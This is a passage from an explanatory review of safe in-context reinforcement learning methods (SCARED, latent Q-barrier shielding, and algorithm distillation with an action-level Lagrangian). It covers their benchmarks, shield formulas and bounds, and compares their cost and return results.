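The practical algorithm also appears to depart from the formula by updating the multiplier with the highest cost measured in a history, not the highest expected cost. (The published pseudocode resets the running maximum in every episode, which is presumably a misprint.) Using the measured cost probably makes the algorithm more cautious. If each of 50 episodes has a 5 per cent chance of going over the budget, 92 per cent of histories contain at least one that does. The multiplier can then keep rising even when the expected cost is well within the budget.

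### Hidden obstacles and hidden speed limits

Moeini and colleagues built three simulated benchmarks in which the agent has to discover what is dangerous:

- SafeDarkRoom is a 9×9 grid with one goal and 25 obstacles. The agent knows its own position but sees neither the goal nor the obstacles. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal, which ends the episode, and a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle.
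- SafeDarkMujoco is the continuous version, with a simple point robot or a car. Neither has a range sensor, so the robot learns about an obstacle by running into it.
- SafeVelocity uses the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, with a speed threshold that changes from task to task.

A deployment lasts 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on the grid and 20 episodes of up to 75 steps in the other environments. The transformer's context holds up to 1,500 steps, enough for the whole deployment.

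On the grid and in the navigation tasks, the layout changes between training and testing. Earlier tests of in-context agents held out some goal positions, but these often lay between positions used in training, so a network could succeed by interpolating. Moeini and colleagues instead place goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\propto e^{-\alpha\,d(x)},\qquad p_{\text{test}}(x)\propto e^{\alpha\,d(x)}$$

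where $d(x)$ is the distance of square $x$ from the centre.

They prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, but the experiments use $\alpha=0.5$. At that value, the formula places about one in five training goals and three in five test goals on the outermost ring of the grid. If the code follows the formula, edge goals are less common in training but not new at test time. The proof uses squared distances, which would make the shift much sharper. The velocity tests are easier because the held-out speeds come from the same range as the training speeds.

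### More episodes and larger budgets

The main baseline is Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), a version of algorithm distillation trained on histories from PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner that adjusts a penalty on cost during training. Safe AD takes two control inputs, the remaining budget and a target for the reward still to come, whereas SCARED needs only the budget. An operator has to supply both of Safe AD's inputs and may easily ask for a combination that is impossible on the new task.

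In all five environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the history grew. Unlike Xu and Zhu's method, it also responded to the budget, and its total return was higher when the budget was larger. The highest cost of any episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it.

Safe AD came closest on the grid, where it showed the same pattern but improved more slowly. In the navigation tasks, its return rose but its cost did not fall. On Ant, its cost rose and its return fell with experience. It also responded inconsistently to the budget, and on the grid its return tended to fall as the budget grew. Safe AD needed about 4 million steps of experience on the grid, including the recorded histories, while SCARED needed about 1 million.

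SCARED did better with a longer context and poorly with a short one, whereas Safe AD did better with a short one. Moeini and colleagues suggest that an agent has more difficulty connecting an action with its distant consequences when it learns only from a fixed set of records.

Some of the budgets in these tests are loose. The grid budgets went up to 10, but an agent that wandered evenly over the grid for 30 steps would incur a cost of only about 9, because obstacles cover 31 per cent of it. Small budgets test safety better, but the learning curves average over all the budgets. Costs also fall from one episode to the next, so the agent takes its greatest risks in the first episodes, when it knows least about the task. This still satisfies the constraint if those episodes stay within the budget.

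### A check against the remaining budget

SCARED may have learned to be careful, but nothing in it checks an individual action before the agent takes it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from largely the same group, adds such a check to a SCARED policy. An encoder summarises the history and the current state as a vector $z_t$, the latent state. Four critics, trained along with the policy, then predict the cost of the rest of the episode if the agent takes action $a$, and the shield uses the highest of their predictions, $\hat Q_C^+(z_t,a)$. The barrier is the remaining budget $B_t$ minus that prediction:

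$$b_t(a)=B_t-\hat Q_C^+(z_t,a)$$

A negative value means the action will probably exceed the budget. All network weights stay fixed during deployment, but the barrier changes as the history grows and the remaining budget shrinks.

The standard version is a soft shield, which makes exceeding the budget less likely without ruling it out. If an action's barrier $b_t(a)$ is negative, the shield multiplies the action's probability by $e^{b_t(a)}$. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and three equally likely actions have predicted costs of 1, 3 and 5. Their new probabilities are 71, 26 and 4 per cent, so the agent takes an action predicted to exceed the budget about three times out of ten. When actions are continuous, the shield compares eight samples from the policy.

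The version used in the experiments is looser than the definition. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the grid and velocity tasks, and by 1.5 in the navigation tasks, before subtracting the cost predicted by the critics. An action's predicted cost can therefore exceed the remaining budget by 25% or 50% without penalty.

A hard shield excludes every action with a negative barrier and, if no actions are left, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The paper uses the soft version because a small error by the critics can move an action across a hard threshold. The two performed about equally in most environments. On the half-cheetah, the hard shield earned more reward but had higher costs, so a stricter rule isn't necessarily safer when the predictions behind it are poor.

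### How fast the margin can shrink

The paper's theorem limits how much of the margin the agent can lose in one step. If $b_{t+1}^*$ is the highest barrier value among the actions available at the next step, then

$$b_{t+1}^*\ge b_t(a_t)-\Delta_t-L\varepsilon$$

The term $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critics underestimated the cost. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the predicted cost is 2, which leaves a margin of 1. The step costs 1, and afterwards the lowest prediction for the rest of the episode is 1.5. The first prediction should have been $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.5 and the margin shrinks to 0.5. The last term accounts for errors in a model of how the latent state changes. In it, $\varepsilon$ is the largest prediction error and $L$ measures how sensitive the critics are to such errors.

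Under the bound, an agent that starts an episode with a non-negative margin can exceed its cost limit by at most the sum of these errors over the episode, plus a term for each step at which it did not choose the lowest-cost action. An error of 0.1 per step could therefore cause an excess of 3 in a 30-step episode. The paper measured a related quantity on test tasks, the share of steps in which the critics' predictions were high enough. This was about 90 per cent in three environments, but only 72 per cent on the grid and 71 per cent on the half-cheetah. The paper therefore presents the theorem as a conditional bound and says that the theorem does not certify the agent's safety in operation.

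### What the shield gained

Compared with SCARED, the shielded agent raised the average return on the grid from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. On Ant, it raised the return from 248 to 324 and cut the cost from 1.34 to 0.34. It was much more cautious on the half-cheetah, where the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35 but the return also fell by 39 per cent. The paper suggests that this was because the errors in predicting the latent state were largest in that environment.

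A filter that only discourages unsafe actions is unlikely to explain a 46 per cent higher return on the grid. With a budget near 1, the shielded agent collected a total return above 40 there and SCARED less than 10, although the shield should make an agent more careful. The additional networks train the encoder that the policy also uses, so the shielded policy differs from plain SCARED even before the shield acts. Part of the gain probably comes from a better summary of the history.

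In the navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED at first. Its costs were lower from the third episode with the point robot, by an average of 25 per cent, and from the second with the car, by an average of 20 per cent. Over whole deployments with varying budgets, however, its costs were only 2 and 1 per cent lower, so the later reductions did little more than offset the early excess.

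The paper's problem statement permits this because it requires only that the average cost over the $K$ episodes stay within the budget, whereas Moeini and colleagues require the cost of each episode to do so. With a budget of 5 and 20 episodes, an agent could incur a cost of 62 in the first episode and 2 in each of the others and still comply. In the tests, the average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero, which is where a limit on average cost comes closest to ruling out accidents.

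### A teacher that spends its budget deliberately

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* returns to imitation and examines whether Safe AD failed because it had poor examples to imitate. PPO-Lagrangian's histories show a policy improving under one fixed cost limit, but not how to search for an unknown goal while incurring little cost, or what to do when little of the budget is left. In the earlier tests, Safe AD had negative returns in every episode on the half-cheetah and Ant, and with the car it reached the goal only about one time in twenty.

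The paper replaces these histories with those of a specially designed teacher, which receives only the information that the student will have. The teacher first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, using more of the budget when more remains. It then follows an expert policy that makes the best use of what it has found.

On the grid, the teacher tries a new move with probability $0.1+0.9\,B/B_{\max}$, where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the data. Otherwise it waits, but never more than twice in a row. With the full budget it explores at every step, and with a third of it left, it explores 40 per cent of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest path on which it has never incurred a cost.

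The velocity tasks have no warning sign, so the teacher has to exceed the speed limit to find it. It speeds up slightly every 25 steps until it incurs a cost, then returns to the last speed that incurred none. It makes each attempt only if the remaining budget can cover it, with a reserve of at least 1. If the budget is too small for the first attempt, the teacher stays at its cautious first speed, much as the delivery robot stays on the detour when no steps that incur a cost are allowed.

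The starting budget also varies between histories, so that the student can learn how behaviour should change with it. To measure the effect, the paper divides all combinations of reward target and remaining budget into 400 cells. On the grid, histories with one fixed budget reach 179 cells, while histories with varying budgets reach all 400. Varying budgets in that environment raised Safe AD's return in the last three episodes by 0.167 and lowered its average cost by about 0.8. Return and cost also improved on the half-cheetah. In the other three environments, Safe AD's return rose, but so did its cost.

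The teacher isn't always safe either. With its best expert, it exceeded the budget in 5 to 13 per cent of episodes, depending on the environment. With a deliberately weaker expert, which supplies half of the training histories, the share reached 33 per cent for the car. A student that imitates these histories also learns from their violations. The design takes a lot of work and requires an engineer who already knows a good deal about how to explore the task safely, because each environment needs its own search rule, expert and signal for switching between them.

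### Adjusting the penalty between episodes

A student trained this way still has no explicit rule for what to do after it overspends. The same paper therefore adds A-Lag (short for action-level Lagrangian), which changes the action probabilities of the finished network:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}$$

Here $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of the next step, measured in standard deviations of the costs in the training data. After each episode, the agent compares its cost with the budget $B_0$ and updates the multiplier:

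$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k)-B_0}{B_{\max}}$$

If the result falls outside the range from zero to a maximum $\lambda_{\max}$, the agent uses the nearest value in the range.

On the grid, $\eta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are both 1 and $B_{\max}$ is 15. Suppose the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 8. The multiplier, which always starts at zero, rises to 0.2. If two actions were equally likely before the update and one has a predicted cost 3 units higher, the probability of the higher-cost action falls from 0.50 to 0.35. At the maximum multiplier of 1, it would be 0.05. The network's weights stay fixed, but the agent now adapts through the multiplier as well as through its history.

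The paper proves that a higher multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[\hat c(a)\big]=-\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\lambda}\big(\hat c(a)\big)\le 0$$

It also states that the result holds only for predicted cost and only if the history stays the same. In deployment, different actions lead to different states and a different history, so the actual cost of an episode may rise with the multiplier, and nothing ensures that the agent meets its budget. The prediction $\hat c$ also covers only one step, so it does not reflect whether a low-cost step leads into a dead end surrounded by obstacles.

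### Lower costs, and usually lower returns

The tests compare A-Lag with a version of Safe AD trained on the same teacher's histories. The return is the average over the last three episodes, and the other figures cover all episodes. The violation rate is the share of episodes over the budget, and the excess is the average amount by which episodes exceed it, counting zero for those that don't. In each cell, the first number is for Safe AD and the second for A-Lag.

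| Environment | Return | Cost per episode | Violation rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 → 0.832 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% | 0.60 → 0.39 |
| Point robot | 0.173 → 0.164 | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.20 → 3.88 |
| Car | 0.489 → 0.461 | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% | 5.84 → 3.99 |
| Half-cheetah | 206.7 → 218.5 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% | 2.46 → 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 → 286.4 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% | 2.17 → 2.23 |

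The average cost fell in all five environments and the final return fell in four. With the point robot and the half-cheetah, the difference in cost is small and may be due to the choice of test tasks. Between 14 and 18 per cent of A-Lag's episodes still went over the budget. A limit on expected cost can allow this, but the rates are high for an operator who wants every episode to stay within the budget.

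Average cost alone is a poor measure of safety. On the half-cheetah, A-Lag has a lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeds the budget more often, though by smaller amounts. On Ant, A-Lag exceeds the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time, compared with Safe AD's 6. Earlier studies in this line of work, including those of SCARED and the latent barrier, judged safety by episode costs without reporting how often and by how much each method exceeded its budget.

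The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement. With the multiplier kept at zero, the network is trained to choose actions in the same way as Safe AD, so any difference between the two comes from chance variation in training. On Ant, that network already had a cost of only 3.54. Turning the multiplier on made violations rarer but raised the cost to 4.08 and the excess from 1.56 to 2.23. On the grid, car and half-cheetah tasks, the multiplier lowered the cost in all three training runs.

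The result also depends on the training data. One experiment varied the share of histories from the better expert and used half as many histories per task. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in only 16 of the 25 combinations. With no histories from the better expert, A-Lag's cost on Ant was 18.95, three times Safe AD's.

These figures don't show how A-Lag compares with SCARED or the latent barrier. The paper leaves both out of its comparison because they train by interacting with the environments, while A-Lag learns from a fixed dataset. The paper's grid is also larger, at 13×13 squares with 50 obstacles, and its velocity limits span a wider range than those in the first SCARED tests.
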